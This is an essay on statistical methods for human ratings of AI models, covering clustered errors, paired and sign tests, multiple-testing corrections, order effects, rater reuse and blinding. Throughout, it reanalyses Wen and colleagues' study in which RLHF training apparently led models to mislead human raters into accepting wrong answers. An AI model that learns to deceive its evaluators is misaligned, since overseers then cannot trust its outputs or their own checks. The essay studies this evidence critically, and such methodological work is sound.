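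Miller applied this to automatically graded tests, where the clusters were groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 math problems in several languages, and only 10% larger than the ordinary one on the reading test RACE-H.

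When each rater rates both models, the scores in the formula should be the differences between the rater's two ratings on each item. Even a weak correlation between differences from the same rater matters when each person rates many items. In the first row of the earlier table, this correlation is only about 0.07, but with 300 pairs per rater the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of between four and five.

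Clustering by rater accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. To account for the choice of items as well, researchers can calculate one variance clustered by rater and another clustered by item, add them, and subtract the ordinary variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. The method needs a few dozen clusters to be reliable. With three raters it tends to underestimate the uncertainty, and no formula can make up for having so few raters.

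### How should researchers divide a budget?

Advice on how many people should rate each item seems contradictory. In the Google Research post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) argue that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, when the total number of ratings is fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item can be better than collecting fewer. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

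Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which the Google post summarizes, simulated two models that label text, for example as toxic or harmless, and compared their labels with people's. One model reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item, and the other did so with some added noise. The simulation tested how many ratings a study would need to tell the two models apart.

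The best number of ratings per item depended on the score. When researchers compared only the most popular label for each item, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five real datasets. When they compared the full spread of opinion, the best designs had 40 to 240 ratings per item and needed 1,000 ratings or fewer in total. Measuring that spread takes several ratings per item, since one rating can't show whether people are split 50–50 or 90–10.

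The designs with many ratings per item contain very few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight items. That can be enough in a simulation that adds the same proportion of noise to every item, but real models often do well on some items and badly on others. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or test their recommendations by collecting new data.

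Most of the studies covered here compare average scores or approval rates. By the variance formula, these comparisons are more precise when the same number of ratings is spread over more items. If we use the invented variances from the table and ignore variation among raters, 600 pairs of ratings give a standard error of 0.068 on 600 items and 0.077 on 300 items rated twice.

Several ratings per item are useful when researchers need a dependable score for each item. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, with about five raters per conversation. They used a crossed model to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations. Reliability for accuracy rose from 0.30 with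 one rater to 0.69 for the average of about five. For how human the recommender seemed, it rose from 0.12 to 0.41.

Müller and colleagues also report that a simpler statistical model without a rater term gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which they attribute to differences in raters' strictness. But because they assigned conversations at random, the reliability of a single rating should be similar with or without the rater term. The zeros look more like a failure of the fitting software, so a surprising variance component is worth checking with a second method.

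The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by resampling real raters together with their ratings. They used a safety dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. In a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for who gave each rating increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

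Recruiting more raters costs money, because each one needs screening and training. Survey statisticians have a formula for the best compromise when raters get different items:

pairs per rater = √[(cost per rater / cost per pair) × (σ²(item-by-model) + σ²(noise)) / σ²(rater-by-model)]

Suppose it costs $20 to screen and train a rater and $2 for each pair of outputs they rate. With the variances from the table, the best design has each rater judge about 12 pairs. A budget of $4,400 then pays for 100 raters and 1,200 pairs, and the standard error is about 0.07. With only three raters, the same budget pays for 2,170 pairs, but the standard error is about 0.26. The variances have to come from a pilot or an earlier study. A pilot with only two or three raters will give a poor estimate of the variance that matters most here, which is how much people differ in the models they prefer.

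## What does a paired test on each rater's scores show?

Researchers can avoid modeling raters and items separately by computing one number for each rater, the difference between that rater's average scores for two models. They then use a paired t-test on raters to test whether these differences average zero. Wen and colleagues used this test to compute their p-values.

### How the test works

Suppose six raters score models A and B on the same six items, using a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows each rater's score for A minus their score for B. The numbers are invented.

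| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.17 |
| Rater 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Rater 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Rater 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.00 |

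The test uses only the last column. The six averages have a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.39. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of raters gives a standard error of 0.16, and

t = mean difference / standard error = 1.00 / 0.16 ≈ 6.2

With six raters, a t that large has a p-value of 0.002. To be significant, t must exceed 2.57 with six raters, 2.26 with ten and 2.03 with 35.

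A rater's strictness cancels out, as in any within-rater comparison. The test also handles clustering by rater, because a rater with 500 judgments contributes only one number. Medical researchers use the same idea when they randomize whole hospitals instead of patients. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, reducing each cluster to one summary lets researchers treat the summaries as independent and apply standard tests. *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*, the plan for a blood transfusion trial with six clusters, uses this method because it works well even with very few clusters.

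### What the test leaves out

Items 1 and 2 in the table account for 33 points of A's 36-point lead. Another six items might include none like them, but the p-value doesn't account for this. All six raters saw the same items, so they all favored A for the same reason, and their agreement makes the standard error small. Because the test treats the items as fixed, it supports the claim that other raters would prefer A on these six items, but not that they would prefer A on new ones.

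The test also gives every rater equal weight. If raters are wrong 40% of the time, the difference in error rates for someone who judged five outputs per model has a standard error of about 31 percentage points from chance alone. For someone who judged 50 per model, it is about 10 points. Equal weights are reasonable if the question is how the average rater responds, but the noisiest raters can then add a lot of uncertainty. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, reviewers wrote between two and seven reviews each. The AI-ranked ideas led on novelty by 0.80 points when reviews were weighted equally and by 0.94 when reviewers were weighted equally. The second comparison excluded nine of the 79 reviewers, presumably because they had not scored both kinds of idea.

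Item difficulty cancels out of the difference between a rater's scores for two models only if the rater judges both models on the same items. Suppose raters are wrong about 60% of hard items and 20% of easy ones. If a rater gets four hard items and one easy one from model A, and one hard item and four easy ones from model B, the rater's expected error rate would be 24 points higher for model A even if the models were identical.

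This applies to Wen and colleagues' study, because no rater saw the same question twice, and it made the test there more cautious. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty largely cancels out of the overall average if every output gets the same number of judgments. But difficulty still widens the spread among raters, which the test uses to calculate its standard error. Because raters mostly had different questions, that spread also reflects the choice of questions, unlike in the table above.

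### What do the p-values in Wen and colleagues' study imply?

Wen and colleagues report p-values for the changes in raters' error rates but no standard errors or confidence intervals. We can calculate these from the p-values if we assume that all 35 reading raters and all 10 programming raters took part, and that the average difference per rater equals the published change in the error rate.

| Setting | Change in error rate | p-value | Implied t | Implied standard error | Implied 95% interval |
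|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +7.4 points | 0.003 | 3.2 | 2.3 points | 3 to 12 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +15.6 points | 0.003 | 3.2 | 4.9 points | 6 to 26 |
| Programming | +14.4 points | 0.049 | 2.3 | 6.3 points | 0 to 29 |

The programming result is therefore consistent with anything from almost no increase in the error rate to a doubling. With ten raters, a standard error of 6.3 points means the individual differences had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If each rater judged about 25 programs per model, chance variation in single judgments would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 14 points, so training probably affected some raters much more than others.

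Very different changes among the raters could produce the same p-value. Nine raters' error rates might have risen by about 21 points while the tenth's fell by 42, or eight might have risen by 10 points, one fallen by 5 and one risen by 69. Both patterns have an average of 14.4 and a p-value just under 0.05, but in the second, one person accounts for almost half of the average. Publishing the ten differences would show how each rater's error rate changed.

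The general-reward result has a different problem. With about 250 judgments per model, random variation in individual judgments alone should produce a standard error of about 4.4 points, no matter how many each rater made. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies a standard error only about half that, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. With a standard error of 4.4 points, a 7.4-point rise should have a p-value of about 0.1.

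One possible explanation is that the test used unweighted error rates, whose average difference could have been larger than the weighted 7.4 points. A difference of about 14 points would fit the p-value. Or raters may have made nearly four times as many judgments as we assumed, but that many would be hard to fit into the reported 150 hours. The task-specific result doesn't have this problem.

The test also doesn't cover the study's main result, the rise in the false positive rate. Evaluation errors also include correct outputs that raters rejected, and these seem to account for almost a third of the increase in errors in the task-specific setting.

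We can roughly test the false positive rates. With 100 independent judgments per model on the items both models got wrong, the two reading increases are about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the programming increase is 2.7. If the true change also varied by about 15 points between programmers, the programming increase would be only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, just short of significance with ten raters. The evidence that raters accepted more wrong answers is strong for reading and borderline for programming.

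### Counting the raters who got worse

A sign test uses only the share of raters whose error rate rose, which was 90% for programming. If training had no effect and no rater tied, each rater would be equally likely to get better or worse. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one among ten raters would then be 22 in 1,024, or about 0.02.

This p-value is lower than the t-test's 0.049 because the sign test doesn't use the size of the changes, so one extreme rater can't inflate the standard error. For the same reason, the test doesn't estimate how much worse raters became. Nine increases of one point would give the same p-value as nine increases of 30.

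A percentage reported for a small group can also be checked against the whole numbers of people that could produce it. Of 35 raters, 25 is 71.4%, which matches the 71% reported for the task-specific reward, and a sign test on that split gives a p-value of 0.017. But 26 of 35 is 74% and 27 of 35 is 77%, so no whole number of raters gives the 76% reported for the general reward. Among groups of up to 35 people, only those of 17, 21, 25, 29, 33 or 34 can produce a percentage that rounds to 76%.

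Ties could explain the percentage without any mistake by the researchers. With about seven judgments per model, around one rater in five would have the same error rate for both models. If the researchers left those raters out, the percentage could mean 22 of 29. Some raters may also have dropped out or judged only one of the models. The sign test gives p = 0.003 if the percentage means 26 of 34 and p = 0.049 if it means 13 of 17, so the direction of the result is fairly safe. But the strength of the evidence depends on the missing number of raters, which readers also need for the t-test.

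### Correcting for several tests

When there is no real effect, each test has a 5% chance of a significant result, and three independent tests have a 14% chance of at least one. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be below 0.0167. Only the two reading results meet that threshold; the programming result does not.

Holm's correction gives the same protection against any false positive as Bonferroni's but is less strict. Researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. All three results pass. Since Holm's method works whenever Bonferroni's does and never rejects fewer null hypotheses, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's. However, the programming result would fail if there had been a fourth, unpublished test with a p-value above 0.05, because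 the threshold for programming would then be 0.025 instead of 0.05.

Whether a correction is needed also depends on the claim. Wen and colleagues need one if they claim that training raised errors in at least one setting, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If they claim that it raised errors in all three, every test has to be significant, so they can use a threshold of 0.05 for each.

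The number of tests grows quickly as researchers compare more models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs. Without a correction, 19% of the simulated studies produced at least one false difference, compared with 4% under Bonferroni's correction. Among six real models that answered 1,497 automatically graded questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterward.

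One of those three passed in a paired test but narrowly missed in a mixed-effects model, where its p-value was 0.0034 and Bonferroni's threshold was 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes concludes that the result depends on which of two defensible methods researchers use. But it would pass in the mixed-effects model too under Holm's correction, because two smaller p-values had already passed, which raises the next threshold to 0.0038.

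Si and colleagues describe the p-values in their test by reviewer as Bonferroni-corrected, but they appear to be uncorrected. For feasibility, 65 reviewers' scores for the hand-picked AI ideas and the human ideas differed by an average of 0.08 points, with a p-value of 0.74. If that value had already been multiplied by five for the correction, the reviewers' differences would have had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. A standard deviation that small is implausible, because individual scores varied by nearly 2 points and each reviewer wrote only a few reviews.

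The uncorrected reading fits well. Under that reading, the excitement result for the AI-ranked ideas, with a reported p-value of 0.01, would have a corrected value between about 0.03 and 0.08, so it may not be significant.

### Other tests on the same data

Other methods give very different results for the six raters and six items in the first table, although the average difference is 1.00 with every method.

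| Method | What it treats as a sample | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on all 36 differences | Single judgments | 0.25 | p < 0.001 |
| Paired test by rater | Raters | 0.16 | p = 0.002 |
| Paired test by item | Items | 0.59 | p = 0.15 |
| Mixed-effects model | Raters and items | 0.60 | p = 0.15 |
| Bootstrap | Raters and items | 0.57 | 95% interval about −0.1 to 2.2 |
| Permutation test by rater | Raters | – | p = 0.03 |
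| Permutation test by item | Items | – | p = 0.25 |

**The item-paired test** uses the bottom row of the first table. It averages over raters and checks whether A's lead would hold on other items with the same panel. This is the usual test for automatically graded benchmarks, which have no raters, and it also suits an organization that wants to know what its own fixed panel would prefer.

A mixed-effects model is the right choice for a claim meant to hold for new raters and new items, if the study has enough raters and items. It estimates the variance components of the crossed design and combines them into one standard error. For two AI models and complete data, the paired t-test is a special case of the mixed-effects model, as Mandujano Reyes shows for tests by item.

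The statistical model must allow the difference between AI models to vary across raters and items. Statisticians call the terms that do this random slopes, while random intercepts describe only how strict each rater is and how difficult each item is. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) included a slope for each AI model in its analysis of how crowd workers' ratings varied. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code with intercepts only, but advises adding slopes when the same session or item appears under several conditions, unless the software can't fit them. Leaving slopes out can produce false positives many times more often than intended.

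*ScholarEval* (2025) used a mixed-effects model to compare two AI systems that assess research ideas. Its researchers rejected a t-test because each participant supplied several ideas, so the ratings were not independent. That rules out a t-test on individual ratings, but if each participant rated both systems, the researchers could still have averaged each person's score differences and run a paired test. Their published formula has one term per participant, which accounts for some participants rating more strictly than others, but apparently not for participants preferring different systems.

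Mixed-effects models can also fail without an obvious warning. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero although the data were clustered, so the model did not correct for the clustering. Something similar may have happened in Si and colleagues' model for expected effectiveness. The standard error is 0.14 for the AI-ranked ideas but 0.24 for the same number of hand-picked ideas. The model gives a p-value of 0.027 for a difference that was not significant in any of the three simpler tests.

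Having few raters can also lead to too many false positives. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found by simulation that mixed-effects models without a small-sample correction gave too many false positives with as many as 70 clusters. With the correction, the error rates were right in every scenario. A study with ten raters should therefore use a corrected model or a test on one summary value per rater.

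**A bootstrap** repeatedly draws six raters and six items at random, with replacement, and averages the differences for the drawn raters on the drawn items. The spread of these averages estimates the standard error. In the example, the estimate is slightly too small, as is usual with so few raters and items. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Wen and colleagues' study has both, since it combines strata, weights and a rate computed on a subset. Resampling items within each stratum and recalculating the weighted results each time would have given confidence intervals for every rate, including the false positive rate.

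**A permutation test** assumes that if the models are equally good, swapping their labels wouldn't change the results we'd expect. With six raters, there are 64 ways to keep or swap each rater's labels. Only the actual labels and their complete reversal give a lead as large as 1.00, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. That is the smallest p-value possible with six raters, and with five no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. The test is useful when there are too few raters to trust the t-test's assumption of a roughly normal distribution. But researchers still have to decide whether to swap labels by rater or by item, and here that choice changes the conclusion.

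### What can a robustness check establish?

Wen and colleagues presented their paired test as a check that they hadn't just recruited a few people who were especially easy to persuade. The test addresses that concern fairly well, because most raters got worse in every setting. A few such people therefore can't explain the reading results, although one person could still account for much of the average increase in programming.

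Passing several tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all use the same data. If Si and colleagues happened to recruit people with unusually dull ideas, the AI ideas would look more novel whether the unit of analysis was the review, the idea or the reviewer. Only new ideas from other people could rule that out. Running several tests is more useful when their results differ, because the difference shows which source of variation matters. But researchers who choose a test after seeing the results can pick the one that favors their claim.

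None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. Wen and colleagues report one trained model for each setting, but their claim is about what this kind of training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues' reruns varied, with some models almost always answering A and others B. Raters might find some of these models more convincing than others. With more raters, researchers could measure one model's effect more precisely, but they would have to train several models to find out how much the effect varies between runs.

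## Can the same people rate more than one model?

Having each rater judge both models is a good design for most comparisons, and a paired test requires it. But studies also reuse people in other ways, each with its own risk.

| Kind of reuse | Gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One rater judges several models | Strictness cancels out, and researchers recruit fewer people | Earlier outputs influence later scores |
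| One rater sees the same item again | Difficulty cancels out too, and the rater reads less | The rater has learned something about the answer |
| One group rates in several experiments | Lower cost | All the results share the same luck |
| Raters also supplied training data, gold labels or competing outputs | Researchers can use scarce experts twice | Raters have an interest in the outputs, or the model has learned their habits |

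### How one output affects the next score

Raters get quicker with practice and careless with fatigue, and a mediocre answer can look worse after an excellent one. In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), two groups of workers scored items in different orders, and the groups' scores differed (p < 0.01), as we would expect if people judge each item against the ones they have already seen. Similarly, one annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several very subjective ones in a row.

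In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored Japanese translations by nine AI systems and a human, seeing one to four versions at a time. With three versions, the average time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and different raters' scores were slightly closer together. But a translation scored about half a point lower on a 100-point scale when it appeared beside a stronger one. That drop is small compared with the 22 points between the best and worst systems, but larger than the 0.3 points between the top two.

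The number of translations shown at once mattered more. The worst system scored 58 when its translation was shown alone and 69 when it was shown beside one other, while the best system's score rose only from 80 to 85. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare scores collected in different formats.

### Does changing the order solve the problem?

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing the models to different raters in different orders. With two models, this produces a two-period crossover design. In the invented example below, the true approval rates are 60% for model A and 50% for model B.

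| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters | A: 60% | B: 42% |
| The other half | B: 50% | A: 60% |

Raters who have just seen A's thorough answers approve only 42% of B's, compared with 50% among raters who see B first. Seeing B first doesn't change A's scores. Averaged over both groups, A's approval rate is 60% and B's is 46%, so A's lead appears to be 14 points instead of 10.

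Counterbalancing does remove effects that are the same for both models. If tiredness lowered every rate in the second session by 5 points, each model would lose 2.5 points on average and the lead wouldn't change. In general,

error in A's lead = (effect on A of seeing B first − effect on B of seeing A first) / 2

which here is (0 + 8) / 2 = 4 points. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show that counterbalancing relies on the two effects being equal on average, which researchers can't verify in advance. Contrast almost always breaks this condition, because a strong model pushes a weak one's scores down while a weak model pushes a strong one's up. Recruiting more raters would make the estimate of 14 more precise but no closer to 10.

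The first session alone gives the correct lead of 10 points, but using only that session discards half the data, and differences in strictness between the two groups no longer cancel out. Researchers can also check for bias by comparing A's lead in the two sessions, which is 10 points in the first and 18 in the second. This check is weak because, even if the four rates are equally precise and independent, the difference between the two leads has twice the standard error of the overall lead. A bias as large as the overall lead's standard error would therefore produce a difference of only one standard error. A break between sessions allows fatigue and contrast to fade, but raters may still remember a model's habits.

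Ho and Min also suggest choosing the second condition at random, so that some people get the same one twice. Rating studies can go further by choosing the model at random for every item. An output from A is then followed equally often by one from A and one from B. If seeing A's output shifts the next rating by the same amount for both models, the shift cancels out when the models are compared. Ho and Min still advise against within-person designs unless practical constraints require them. That seems too cautious for ratings, because raters differ so much in strictness.

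With more than two models, researchers often use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each model appears once in every position. The simplest square moves the list along by one each time (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), but then B always comes right after A unless it is first. A Williams design avoids this:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
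| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

An even number of models can be balanced with one order per model, so that each model comes right after each of the others exactly once. An odd number of conditions needs two orders per condition. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of when AI agents should ask users for confirmation, used six orders for its three kinds of task.

Even in a Williams design, no model follows itself, so the best model only follows weaker ones. If each score falls by a fraction λ of the previous output's quality, the gap between any two models' average scores is multiplied by 1 + λ/m, where m is the number of models. With λ = 0.2, a ten-point gap becomes 11 points with two models but only 10.2 with ten.

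### Judging the same question twice

Wen and colleagues did not let any rater judge the same question twice. On the reading task, a second judgment would have given the rater another three minutes with the passage. It could also have revealed the answer, because each question had only two options and a rater who saw the two models choose differently would know that one of them was wrong. If both models chose the same wrong option, the second argument might seem to confirm the first, which would raise the false positive rate for whichever model came second.

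When raters judge correctness, the rule is probably worth the loss of precision. It can't apply to preference studies, because raters have to see both outputs for the same item.

### Rating ten models for a month

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) reused its raters more than most studies do. Each of 47 unpaid volunteers rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, 620 answers in all, for how closely they matched an expert's reference answer. This took each person about 60 hours over a median of 30 days. To limit fatigue and order effects, the researchers allowed at most 60 ratings per session and set the order with a Latin square.

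Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 49 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible score), while the other eight models averaged between 78 and 81. Contrast is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because with ten models and λ = 0.2 it would add less than a point.

Other parts of the design are more of a problem. Three of the models came out in January 2026, but the rating period began in December, so anyone who started then couldn't have shuffled all ten models' answers. Each volunteer also collected their own answers from the models' websites, so no two rated the same set. The study therefore can't separate disagreement among raters from variation in the models' answers.

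Aledhari and colleagues describe the 29,140 ratings as independent, although each person gave 620 of them. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the questions, which treats the 47 raters as fixed. Their mixed-effects model accounts for some raters being stricter than others, but not for raters favoring different AI models. The gap of about 30 points would probably remain if the analysis accounted for these preferences. The claim that the other eight models are equivalent to within 5 points is less secure.

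### Two comparisons with one baseline

In the reading task, Wen and colleagues compared two trained models with the same initial model. They don't say whether both comparisons used the same ratings of the initial model, or whether the same people took part in both. The initial model's error rate differs slightly between the comparisons, but weighting the same ratings differently could produce that gap. The reported 150 hours of work don't settle whether the ratings were shared either, because the total is close to the estimates for both cases. Assuming one judgment per output and including the follow-up experiment, separate ratings for each comparison would take about 159 hours and shared ratings about 146.

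When two trained models are compared with the same baseline measurement, the second result adds less to the first than it would with a separate baseline. If T₁ and T₂ are the trained models' error rates and B is the baseline's, then T₁ − B and T₂ − B both contain the same chance error in B. If the three rates are independent and equally precise, the two differences have a correlation of 0.5. If neither kind of training has any effect, the chance that both comparisons are significant in the same direction is about 1 in 110 with a shared baseline, compared with about 1 in 800 with separate ones.

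Sharing a baseline is still often sensible, because it saves money and the baseline cancels out when researchers compare the trained models with each other. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting more ratings of the baseline. For k comparisons, the most efficient number is about √k times the number collected for each trained model.

Sharing raters creates a similar dependence. If the reading raters were unusually easy to persuade, both reading results would be too high, and the two p-values of 0.003 would not be independent confirmations. The programming task used different people, so it is a more independent test, but its result is only borderline.

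### Raters who helped make what they judge

In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, 24 of the 79 reviewers had also written ideas for it. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution. But the five highest-scoring ideas earned their writers a $1,000 bonus, so a reviewer who had written an idea could gain by giving rival human ideas low scores, which would make the AI ideas look better. The effect was probably small, because each reviewer scored only about four ideas and couldn't easily tell which came from people. Writers might also have become harder to impress after working on a similar topic for hours. Comparing the scores the 24 writers gave with those the other 55 reviewers gave would test both possibilities.

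Wen and colleagues based their reward for programming on the testing habits of "our subjects" in a pilot, apparently some of the same students who later judged the programs. The trained model may therefore mislead those students more than it would mislead programmers who test differently. This fits the claim that training exploits the people whose feedback it uses, but the effect may differ in size for other people.

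In 2022, OpenAI's researchers tested whether InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had just learned the tastes of the contractors whose examples and rankings they used to train it. They had both those contractors and a second group, who had produced no training data, judge its outputs. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned the first group's tastes. But the second group came from the same suppliers, so the test provides little evidence about users in general.

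The people who write the gold labels should also be different from the people who are evaluated against them. People seldom disagree later with a label they wrote, so their error rate in the evaluation will look too low.

### What happens when researchers remove raters?

Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their 45 reading raters after the practice round. This didn't obviously favor either model, but it changed the population the results apply to, and a chatbot's users include people like the raters they dropped.

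Someone who approves everything has a false positive rate of 100% both before and after the model's training. If all ten had been like this and had stayed in the study, the rate with the task-specific reward would have risen by 19 points (from about 54% to 73%) instead of 24 (from 41% to 65%). If the ten were merely easier to persuade, keeping them could have made the increase larger.

Ten practice judgments are also too few to measure a person's accuracy. A rater who is right 60% of the time, which is about average for this task, will get four or fewer out of ten right about one time in six.

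Aledhari and colleagues trained their raters to agree with experts. After discussing practice answers as a group, raters had to match at least 80% of the expert scores before they could continue. The high agreement reported among raters (0.84) therefore describes people who had practiced giving the expected scores. The researchers dealt better with an outlier, a rater who gave the least favorable ratings in 68% of the combinations of model and question. They kept this person in the main analysis and reported that the main findings held when this person was excluded.

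Removing individual ratings after seeing them is riskier. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes an example found during ReproHum, a project that repeats published human evaluations. Four raters scored each text, and the researchers deleted every score more than one median absolute deviation from the median, although the usual cutoff is three. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their median, so a cutoff of one can delete up to half of them.

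Thomson and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented scores from 0 to 2. If the four raters give a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0, the rule deletes the 2 and the 0, and the raters seem to agree perfectly. If they give 2, 2, 0 and 0, it deletes nothing. The rule therefore hides mild disagreement but not the most extreme kind. In another experiment, the researchers kept all the ratings of only one participant, whom they considered the most experienced. Thomson and colleagues recommend setting exclusion rules before the study starts.

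Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the percentage that random removal reverses.

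The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half on a 100-point scale. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half that much, though the abstract presents the full 13 points as the shift caused by filtering. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

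### Repeating items on purpose

Researchers can measure a rater's consistency by having them rate a few items again later. Half the variance of the differences between the first and second ratings estimates the variance of the rater's random noise. Without repeats, researchers can't tell this noise from a stable difference of opinion about an item.

Recent results vary widely:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. This is a lenient standard, because two scores picked at random would be that close 52% of the time.
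- In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in the same descriptions twice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for English phrasing in Italian text.
- In *Contrastive ESA*, two scores by the same translator for the same translation, shown alone, differed by an average of 10 points out of 100. Scores by different translators differed by 20.

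Ghafouri and colleagues also searched an existing dataset, PRISM, for pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. PRISM's participants often scored several models' replies side by side, so contrast with the other replies may explain some of these differences.

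Asking raters to explain their choices is no substitute for repeating items. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose one AI response from each pair, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected.

Consistent raters can still be wrong. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an example score before rating gave scores closer to it, and their ratings were generally more consistent. Repeating items adds little work, though. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation for Nigerian languages, added only 30 repeats to each survey of 600 items.

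## When is a comparison blind?

Blinding keeps raters or analysts from knowing which model produced an output. Even if a study removes the models' names, people may still have other information that affects the result.

| What researchers can hide | What can happen if people know it |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Raters score the model's reputation |
| Which outputs belong together | Raters form an opinion of one model and apply it to that model's later outputs |
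| The hypothesis | Raters look for the effect that the researchers predict |
| The expected winner | Raters give that model the benefit of the doubt |
| The condition labels in the data | Analysts choose exclusions, cutoffs or tests that favor one model |

The last row concerns analysts. They can work with the models labeled X and Y, and learn which is which only after they have settled every choice about the analysis.

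### How much does knowing the source change ratings?

To measure the effect of a label, researchers show people the same text under different labels. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) did this with 30 pairs of passages. One passage in each pair came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in 99 styles. The other was GPT-4's attempt at the same style. The study randomly assigned 556 people to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Each person read five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the style.

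| Labels | Share of choices for GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Correct labels turned a small lead for GPT-4 into a small deficit. The gap between correct and swapped labels is 13.7 percentage points, or 0.28 as Cohen's h, a standardized difference between percentages for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The published intervals were calculated as if all 2,780 choices were independent, although each person made five. The finding still holds, because the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero even if each person's five choices had been perfectly correlated.

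The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so part of the effect may come from a famous author's prestige. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with neutral labels, but tested those only on AI judges. The original labels shifted the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, far more than they shifted people's.

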